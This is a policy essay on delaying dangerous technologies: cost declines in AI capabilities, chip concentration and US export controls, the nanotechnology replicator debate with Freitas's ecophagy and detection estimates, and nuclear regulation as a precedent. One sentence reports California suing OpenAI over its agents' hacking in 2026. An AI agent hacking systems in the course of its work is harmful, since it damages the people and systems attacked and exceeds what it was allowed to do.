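Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put AI in the hands of people who don't depend on any of these companies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier on several metrics. Stanford HAI reports that open-weight models briefly caught up in 2024 but fell behind again in 2025, so the gap doesn't always shrink. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so each release permanently reduces what a later measure can achieve.

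The evidence on economic dependence is the weakest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but people who use it often may still be able to do without it. When Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. Dependence also increases the harm from some measures much more than from others. If hospitals and banks come to rely on existing models, switching those models off would do great harm, but a ban on training stronger ones would still let hospitals and banks use the models they have.

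### The frontier and a fixed capability

The most advanced AI models get more expensive to build every year, while reproducing any existing capability gets cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a policy's chances depend on whether it tries to control the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier policy applies to the few developers who can afford to build the most advanced models at the time, while a policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, has to cover more people every year.

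Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could just track large quantities of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but Toner thinks AI is.

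The essay is partly a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic and doesn't reject these tools, but objects to using them to keep a given AI capability scarce indefinitely.

Toner proposes adaptation instead. After the first model with a dangerous capability appears, there is an "adaptation buffer" before that capability becomes widely available, during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies improve their cybersecurity.

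Toner's argument still supports buying time. Toner favors limited delays to the spread of new capabilities, such as keeping frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, because they give defenders more time to adapt. Better forecasts also help, by letting defenders start earlier. The argument excludes AI takeover, where Toner has much less confidence in adaptation, and it does not apply to policies aimed at the frontier, such as restricting chip exports. Those restrictions can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might reduce the number of players who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

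Adaptation works only if the defence is ready before the buffer runs out. Toner wrote that a laptop can often do what once needed a world-class computing cluster after only a couple of years, and Epoch AI estimates a year or less for consumer chips. A year may be enough to stockpile masks, but it is very little time to overhaul the cybersecurity of a national power grid or develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. For defences that are slow to build, it may therefore be better to combine adaptation with a deliberate delay, even a temporary one.

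### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Anyone who wants an existing AI capability can run a model that has it or train a new one. Both are getting cheaper, but at different rates.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

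Suppose running a model at a certain scale costs $1 billion today. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the same job will cost about $77 million after one year, $5.9 million after two and $455,000 after three. A small business could then afford a project that once only a government or a very large company could.

This barrier falls faster at first than a constant rate implies. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, the $1 billion job costs only about $30 million after one year and $3 million after two. By the time a slow measure takes effect, much of the protection from the high price is gone.

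Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the same range as a rough estimate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that, after adjusting for quality, they only about halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. Zhu's result also depends heavily on the benchmarks used to measure quality. Leaving out those that models may have seen in training changes the annual rate by two-thirds.

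The estimates differ, from a halving to a 13-fold fall, partly because the studies measure different things. Zhu's index covers prices across the market, whereas Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score. An attacker can choose the cheapest model, so Roodman and Bye's method fits misuse better. But an attack may need long, reliable work that benchmark questions don't test, and the cost of that work may be falling much more slowly.

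Scher and colleagues use a much lower rate for training, about threefold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher rate for developers catching up with a capability that others already have. In the comments on that post, the figures for three capability levels work out to a 16- to 26-fold fall, and a commenter gives reasons to think the method overstates progress. The table applies these rates to a cost of $1 billion, assuming that training costs fall in line with the computation needed.

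| Cost of a fixed capability | Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $77 million | $5.9 million | $455,000 |
| Training a model (Scher and colleagues) | 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| Training a model (*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*) | 60-fold | $17 million | $278,000 | about $4,600 |

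If training costs fall at the lowest rate, a group with $1 million must wait more than six years to afford a capability that now takes a $1 billion training run. If costs fall 16-fold a year, the wait is two and a half years, and at the highest rate it is less than two. How long limits on training could keep a capability scarce therefore depends heavily on this rate, which is uncertain. The rate matters less once someone publishes or steals the weights of a capable model, because whoever has them pays only to run it.

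### What does not grow

The number of AI chips has multiplied, but few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Even a single supplier's shipments can grow very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was double that of the previous quarter's shipments and equal to that of 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparison.

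Computing power is also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Stewart reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions. The rising price of compute also makes it harder for newcomers to reach the frontier. To match Anthropic's spending on compute, a newcomer would need about four times as much money each year as the year before.

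A government that waits to restrict chip production or exports won't face many more factories when it starts. Such measures affect only chips that haven't yet been made or sold, but while capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of the capacity that will exist a year from now hasn't been built. The same will be true next year if that growth continues. Waiting still has a drawback, because the measures can't affect chips already in use, and better algorithms let those chips do more each year.

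## Delaying dangerous nanotechnology

Unlike AI chips and data centres, which analysts can count, assemblers do not exist, so the case for delaying molecular manufacturing rests on calculations about machines that engineers might one day build. Most of that case goes back to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which he reissued in 2006 as *Engines of Creation 2.0* with a new letter to readers.

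Drexler imagined assemblers that run on fuel or sunlight and copy themselves from common materials. Living things do this too, but Drexler expected engineered replicators to outdo them, much as transistors outdid vacuum tubes. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a danger that people in the field nicknamed "gray goo". Drexler also worried that a state that built the first assemblers could multiply them within days and use them to make weapons it had designed in advance.

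### Drexler's plan for delay

Drexler considers several ways of stopping nanotechnology research and expects all of them to fail. Scientists who refuse to do it leave the work to others, and a national ban lets a more repressive state take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no clear cutoff, because modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military and economic benefits. Inspectors also couldn't be sure that no laboratory anywhere was close to a breakthrough. To impose a ban by force, one power would have to occupy hostile nuclear-armed countries, and the rest of the world would then have to trust that power not to continue the research itself.

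Drexler still wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay", to postpone the threats until people were ready for them. Most of the measures in the book start once somebody has an assembler. Whoever builds the first one would share the benefits through limited assemblers, which make only the products they are programmed to make. Others would then have less reason to develop their own. Researchers would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a workspace no wider than a human hair and a charge that destroys the contents if anyone breaks in. The leader could also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler calls these delaying tactics and expects a rival to succeed eventually.

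The leader would use the time to build "active shields", nanomachines that hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Like Bostrom after him, Drexler expected such a defence to be much harder to design than a replicator, and he thought nobody could build one without assemblers. If so, the most valuable time is between the first assembler and the first hostile replicator. Delaying the first assembler by a year does not change that interval unless it also lengthens the leader's lead over a rival. Drexler's plan is therefore a counterexample to premise 4, that an early month of delay is worth about as much as a late one.

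### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species (Dixon 2000, *Manifest Technology*). Joy called for "relinquishment", or giving up research on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

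Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two nanotechnology researchers, give a fuller reply in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They argue that a ban would not stop everyone and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences, leaving the world unprotected against the least careful developers. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalls that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later bombarded London. This example is weak evidence, because almost seventy years separated the ban from the missiles and many other factors affected which country built them. The general argument is stronger for replicators than for most technologies, because a single defector could be enough to cause a disaster.

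Joy thought a shield against replicators would itself be "outlandishly dangerous" and couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. This is a serious objection, since a shield would be a vast population of machines programmed to destroy things. By late 2003, however, Joy had moved closer to the critics and wanted to "give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle supported banning the most dangerous systems and regulating the safer ones. The remaining dispute was mostly over how much research a ban should cover.

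### Finding a replicator in time

The earlier someone finds an escaped replicator, the easier it is to stop. Suppose a picogram of replicators, roughly the mass of one bacterium, escapes and doubles every day.

| Days after release | Total mass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 picogram |
| 30 | about 1 milligram |
| 50 | about 1 kilogram |
| 60 | about 1 tonne |
| 90 | about 1.2 billion tonnes |

If someone finds the replicators on day 30, a small team may be able to destroy them all. By day 60 there is a tonne of microscopic machines, which the wind may have scattered over a continent. If the clean-up cost is proportional to the mass, the 30-day delay makes it about a billion times higher.

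Better sensors gain little time. If replicators double in mass every day, a sensor a thousand times as sensitive detects them only ten days earlier, because ten doublings multiply the mass by about a thousand. Replicators that doubled every two days would give defenders twice as long at every stage.

Escaped replicators could multiply by repeated doubling, which is a good reason to have sensors and clean-up methods ready before any escape, but isn't in itself a reason to slow the research early. The doubling starts on the day of release, so the same outbreak would grow no faster in 2050 than in 2030, and a government wouldn't face a larger one because it waited to restrain the research.

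### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas calculates what would slow replicators that eat living things. The smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in around 100 seconds, while the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of a single replicator could convert the biosphere into more replicators in about two hours.

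Replicators would first have to spread. At a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the globe from a single site. An attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Shortages of some elements, especially sulphur, could also slow copying by a factor of up to 41 in the designs Freitas examined.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that turning living material into diamond-like machinery releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The biosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer Earth radiates more. With the surface 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs from the sun. The conversion would then take

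5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

Freitas chose 4°C because climatologists would notice such a warming almost at once. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect. If they heated the surface to 100°C, their last doubling could take as little as 12 days, but water would boil, and anything hotter would spoil their food supply. In the daily-doubling example, the replicators would warm the surface by 4°C around day 93, when they weighed about 9 billion tonnes and had consumed less than 1% of the biosphere. If they kept doubling every day, the surface would reach 100°C about five days later, and heat would not force them to slow down until then.

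The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler thought that a nearly reversible chemistry might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. In that case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water, and the 20-month estimate would no longer hold. Freitas knows of no design that efficient, and notes that even after eons of evolution, living things use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

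Replicators could also grow on something other than living things and attack the biosphere later. Freitas works through three such cases.

| Where they grow | How fast | How people might notice |
|---|---|---|
| In the air, on carbon dioxide and sunlight | 2 days to block out the sun | Sunlight dims by 1% about 3.5 hours before the blackout |
| On the seabed, on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide | Copying time of about 17 minutes assumed | Water near the seabed warms once they reach about 20,000 tonnes |
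| On bare rock, on minerals and sunlight | At least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere | Regular sampling of soil and rock |

Airborne replicators are the most worrying case. Freitas suggests that sensitive dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of the concentration that would black out the sky. At the growth rate he assumes, that would give about 14 hours' warning instead of 3.5. As a defence, he proposes launching nanorobots in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites to drag fine nets through the air. One sweep of the atmosphere takes about 24 hours, so the sky could go dark before the first sweep ended. The replicators would then grow much more slowly for lack of sunlight, which would let the defenders catch up.

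An attacker might also let replicators multiply quietly and then order them all to destroy living things at once. Freitas estimates that about 10²¹ monitoring robots could check every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year to catch the replicators while they are still multiplying. Together, the robots would occupy only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts.

Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring could detect every case he examined early enough for an effective defence. But most of the defences require molecular manufacturing as advanced as the attacker's and must be in place beforehand. Today, 20 months' warning would be of limited use, because nobody could build the nets or the monitoring robots. Freitas thinks defenders would have an advantage in a fight, since disabling a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. This is compatible with Drexler's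 view that a defence is harder to design, because a shield might take few resources to run and still take decades to develop.

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial replicators that forage for themselves, with exceptions for biology and computer simulations. He also recommended continuous satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on countermeasures. Only the moratorium is a delay measure, and it is narrow. The other two would speed up the response to an outbreak.

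### Cheap rules written early

In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, drew up voluntary safety guidelines. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, compare the guidelines to the rules biologists adopted for recombinant DNA.

The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can ensure this by making a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They can also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, which prevents the machine from evolving. Other rules require expiry dates and audit trails. Developers who comply might pay less for insurance, while those who refuse should, if possible, lose access to the technology and its markets.

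Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes the similar idea of separating experimental devices from approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply for everyone, so people who wanted the product would not need to break the safety rules.

Writing such rules took little more than workshops and drafts, and following them cost almost nothing because nobody had a product to redesign. Zyvex, the company where Freitas and Merkle worked, endorsed the guidelines in June 2000. The physicist Freeman Dyson found them perhaps "a bit too cautious" but pointed out that people could relax them later. However, voluntary rules don't bind hostile states or careless hobbyists.

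Getting the government involved proved harder. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defences against them. The final law required only a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. A study is one of the cheapest measures available, but this one lost most of its safety content at a time when few people saw the threat as real.

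### Would anyone build one?

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought self-replicating assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 Scientific American article, he argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they had to place, and too sticky to let go of them. An argument like this lowers *p* in the break-even rule, the probability that the threat is real.

Smalley and Drexler exchanged open letters in 2003. In Drexler's account, Smalley refuted only the absurd "nanobots" of popular culture and offered no persuasive argument against the actual technical proposals. Drexler was not a neutral judge, but a National Research Council committee later examined the proposals and didn't dismiss them. According to Drexler, the committee concluded in its 2006 report that the performance of such systems could be calculated in theory but "not predicted with confidence",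 and it called for experiments. The feasibility of molecular manufacturing therefore remains open, and a free-living replicator would be even harder to build.

Drexler had meanwhile changed his mind about what manufacturers would need. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes factories as small as a desktop, in which fixed machinery assembles products from prepared chemicals. He now considered tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient for this work. In conversation notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), he stressed that this kind of manufacturing differs from the kind in *Engines of Creation*.

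A part of such a factory couldn't escape and multiply, because it would stop working once someone removed it. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, said a free-living replicator would have to combine movement, a protective shell, complete blueprints with a computer to read them, a way to digest natural chemicals, and the ability to build, all in one tiny package. The Center saw no risk that manufacturers would produce all this by accident, but it worried about blackmailers and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses.

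If factories don't need free-living replicators, the danger is less likely, and a government can ban the replicators while giving up almost nothing of commercial value. Drexler and a coauthor, Chris Phoenix, supported such a ban in 2004. They also thought that weapons were a more pressing problem because they would be easier to build than replicators and would attract more investment.

### The arms race problem

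In the late 1990s, Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, examined the military danger in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He considered two rivals whose factories can copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. Each generation of delay roughly halves a country's arsenal relative to its rival's, so a country that starts an hour late is four generations behind and its rival has a sixteenfold advantage. Gubrud thought even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. The race would slow only when both sides ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours, so each would be under great pressure to start first.

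Gubrud expects several countries to develop nanotechnology at about the same time, because being a few years early would be very expensive and laggards could catch up cheaply. This undermines Drexler's hope that a careful leader could use a comfortable lead to build shields. Even a country that got ahead would have at most a few years to decide what to do with its lead, and its rivals might meanwhile expand their nuclear arsenals to protect themselves.

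Gubrud's alternative is an international system of arms control, verification and collective security, which he admits would need unprecedented cooperation. He wrote that no race existed yet because no one was close, and that one would probably begin once it seemed that a five-year effort could produce assemblers. This is a better argument for acting early than the growth of replicators. Countries can more easily agree on limits before any of them has a lead to protect, and five years is a short time to negotiate a treaty and set up such intrusive inspections. But governments rarely spend much effort on limiting weapons that may prove impossible to build.

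### Forty years without an assembler

As of late 2026, molecular manufacturing remains a proposal. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) accept that it may never be feasible but list reasons not to dismiss it. Ribosomes in living cells build proteins from molecular instructions, scanning tunnelling microscopes can move single atoms into place, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three scientists who built molecular machines. An Open Philanthropy review from around 2015 found that only a few small nonprofits worked explicitly on molecular manufacturing, though related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

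The losses from restraint over this period would have depended mainly on how broad it was. Freitas's moratorium would have sacrificed almost nothing and gained no visible delay, because there is no sign that anyone was close to building a foraging replicator. Joy's relinquishment could have sacrificed far more. If Drexler is right that no clear line separates nanotechnology from biochemistry, an effective ban would have restricted protein and DNA engineering too. By 2006, researchers could design a new protein in weeks and make a million-atom DNA structure in a day. A strict ban from 2000 onward might have given up 26 years of such work to postpone a danger that still hasn't appeared.

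A successful ban would also have delayed the benefits of molecular manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum think the technology might effectively solve climate change by providing cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They suspect it would do more good than harm, but they can't quantify either and reach no definite conclusion. They also repeat the argument that early attention helps because a field becomes harder to restrict once institutions and careers depend on it.

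The alarm may have caused some delay. Drexler writes that molecular manufacturing was a taboo subject in the United States for a decade, partly because scientists in other kinds of nanotechnology did not want to be associated with gray goo. The organisers of the government's multi-billion-dollar nanotechnology programme, launched in 2001, gave it no money. This is the complaint of someone whose field lost out, and if Smalley was right, there was nothing to delay. But if the taboo did slow the research, little of the extra time was used to develop protection, since Congress had dropped the safety study and the shields were still only an idea.

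The threat could still become real, with less warning than the past forty years suggest. Drexler expected automated engineering systems to speed up the design of assemblers, so rapid progress in AI could shorten the lead time for nanotechnology too. The Foresight guidelines and a ban on foraging replicators would still cause very little disruption. A broad ban on the underlying research would be more disruptive than in 2000, because many more laboratories and companies now depend on that work.

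## Measures that need years: chips, exports, publication and readiness

A government trying to slow molecular manufacturing would struggle to decide which equipment to restrict, because nobody knows what an assembler factory would need. For frontier AI, the obvious choice is specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Most measures aimed at chips, research or researchers take years to have much effect.

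### Chip factories

In 2012 the pseudonymous writer Gwern set out the case for restricting chip factories in an essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern argued that this pace affects which kinds of software people can create, including AI. States could slow it by regulating or stopping the handful of factories that make nearly all advanced chips.

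Gwern was mainly considering how to delay whole brain emulation, the simulation of a person's brain on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. AI written from scratch might have needed far less, so slower chips would have made it more likely to arrive before emulation. But the best AI also needs enormous computing power, so the argument for slowing chips now applies to AI.

The chip industry has become even more concentrated since 2012. Gwern counted 20 companies that could make chips at 130 nanometres, an old standard, but only five at 20 to 22 nanometres. Today TSMC alone makes most of the best AI chips. Factory costs have risen more slowly than the industry once feared. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and Gwern puts TSMC's factory for its 2028 generation at more than $32 billion, so the cost doubles roughly every seven years. Under an old rule of thumb, it would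 double every three or four years. Even doubling every four years would bring it to about $270 billion by 2028.

Accidents provide some evidence of what an interruption does. In 2010 a voltage drop of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba factory cut the world's output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter. In 2011 floods in Thailand struck an area that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Drive prices had been halving every year, but they doubled instead, which Gwern counted as a two-year setback. Gwern then predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014 if the old trend resumed, but it bought only 33. Prices didn't suddenly catch up with the old trend, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about an overhang after a pause. But the industry was also merging into three manufacturers at the time, so the floods don't explain all of the slowdown.

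By a rough calculation, each year of a complete freeze on new AI chips would delay progress by between five and six months. At the yearly rates given earlier, computing capacity grows 2.6-fold and algorithms improve about threefold, so the effective supply of computing grows 7.8-fold a year. With no new chips, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and 7.8-fold growth would take 1.9 years. The delay would be longer if researchers need more chips to find better algorithms, and shorter if AI companies took over chips now used for other work.

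A freeze on all advanced processors would also raise the price of ordinary electronics, and Gwern worried about the effect on poor countries: "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills." A limit on AI chips alone would put most of the cost on chipmakers, AI companies and their customers.

Gwern's plan needed global regulation, and Gwern thought China was very unlikely to join because its government depends on economic growth and sees international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it. At the time, the designer of a Chinese processor predicted that China would match Intel by about 2031, after which the United States and its allies could no longer control the supply of chips on their own.

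### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and a second rule in October 2023 covered most of those too. In December 2024 officials extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip but allowed them again within months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said allowing the sales was necessary to get China to resume shipping critical materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

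Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could still rent them in a data centre in another country. A November 2026 rule requires a licence for such rentals. The US Commerce Department's export bureau says it wants to stop them from getting around existing restrictions, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert chips. One company under scrutiny, Megaspeed, reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China.

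The department announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Officials could move this quickly because a 2018 law let them skip the usual consultation. Companies have 90 days to get a licence or cut off access. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An export rule can therefore take effect within days, although this one closed a gap that had been open for four years.

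China's own chip industry remains far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a larger gap. By its estimate, even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia, so its starting output is below 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output. The two estimates compare different years, but they still leave the size of the gap very uncertain.

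Smuggling memory would not be enough for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce only a ninth as much computing power.

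Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, illustrates the same gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) bases that estimate on satellite images and attributes Huawei's lag in chips to US export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. It projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, an increase of about 75% in well over a year, which is much slower than growth in the world's total.

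But comparing two sites doesn't reveal much about how many chips China has in all. AIAIAI.FYI also reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Horinger's computers use about 170 megawatts, so the diverted chips could use nearly nine times as much power. The ratio in computing capacity would be higher still, because Nvidia's chips are more efficient. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling has undone a good part of what the controls achieved.

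Chinese models have also stayed closer to the frontier than one would expect from the chip figures. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard that American models had always led (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes this to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. American officials and companies acted against all three in November, and Parekh expects the US lead to grow from 3–6 months to nine months.

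Critics object that export controls encourage China to build the chip industry that the United States wants to hold back. Huawei, which the first Trump administration tried to cripple, is now central to Chinese AI. The controls do seem to have strengthened China's motive, but China was already subsidising chipmakers heavily in 2012, and lack of motive isn't its main problem. Somala and Bye find that the controls block Huawei's main ways of expanding, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. The objection is stronger over the longer term, because once China can supply itself, the United States can no longer slow Chinese AI by withholding chips, and a later limit on chips would need China's consent.

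A government can also undo the controls quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

Export controls may not delay the danger even if they work perfectly, because they slow China, while the leading developers are American. The danger could even arrive slightly sooner if chips that Nvidia can't sell in China go to American companies instead. The controls lengthen the American lead over China, which delays the danger only if the leading developers use that lead to slow down.

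### Publication, funding, careers and the law

Other slow measures act on the research itself. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | What it slows | Time to take effect | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication norms | The spread of methods to other developers | Months in one company, years across a field | Outside researchers, who lose access to results |
| Withholding funding | Research that doesn't yet earn money | One to five years, as grants run out | Researchers, and people who would have used the results |
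| Refusing jobs | Projects that depend on a few experts | Months to years | The people who turn the jobs down |
| Liability | Risky releases | Years, while courts decide the first cases | Developers and their customers |
| Licensing | Whatever needs a licence | A year or more to write rules and hire staff | Developers, especially small ones |

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that secrecy can hide the details of a method for a long time, but not the fact that it works. Gwern cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that once the United States had exploded a bomb, any powerful country could build one more easily because it knew that a bomb was possible. But later nuclear powers have tended to build crude weapons, partly because much of the skill involved never appears in documents. AI companies have a further difficulty because they sell access to their models, and rivals can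 train on the outputs.

Publication norms also face organised opposition. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others called for wider use of open-weight models, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the call within two weeks (Scott, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, but Willison quotes it as saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Grant-makers had more influence over AI research when AI earned little. Neural networks, the basis of today's models, may have been delayed by decades because money and attention went to a rival approach. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency closed a ten-year programme to develop machines that think. No grant-maker has that influence now, because the largest AI companies can pay for their own research. Withholding grants was once an easy way to slow AI but is now largely unavailable, which is broadly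 consistent with premise 2.

Refusing jobs may also become less effective over time. Mowshowitz expects employees of AI companies to lose leverage as AI does more of the research, because a company will need each researcher less and a threat to resign will have less effect.

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to delay a risky model. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A developer that must pay for the damage faces an expected cost of $100 million. If waiting three months would halve the risk, the developer gains by waiting as long as the delay costs less than $50 million. But a company worth only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $20 million, and it will wait only if the delay costs less than $10 million. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters. Courts are also slow. CyberScoop has reported that California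 is suing OpenAI over its agents' hacking in the summer of 2026, and a case like that can take years.

### Nuclear power as a precedent

American nuclear power shows how much ordinary regulation can slow a technology. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. No American plant started after 1978 but before 2013 was ever finished. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer worth building, and the slowdown probably affected research elsewhere too. Countries that build reactors today still use types first developed before 1970.

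The harm was large. The United States generated about 3,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000. If nuclear power had reached the predicted share and replaced coal, it would have avoided roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, more than a fifth of the country's emissions. This is an upper limit because the forecast was optimistic, demand grew more slowly than planners expected, and high interest rates and cost overruns would have stopped many plants under any rules.

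All this happened without a world government or a police state, which some people expect a long halt to AI to require. But a reactor is large and expensive and stays in one place, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy. A country that gives up a reactor can get the same electricity from other plants, so it loses little besides money. Governments fear that falling behind in AI would harm them far more than falling behind in reactors. Regulators also weren't trying to buy time; the long delay was a side effect of their efforts to make each plant safer.

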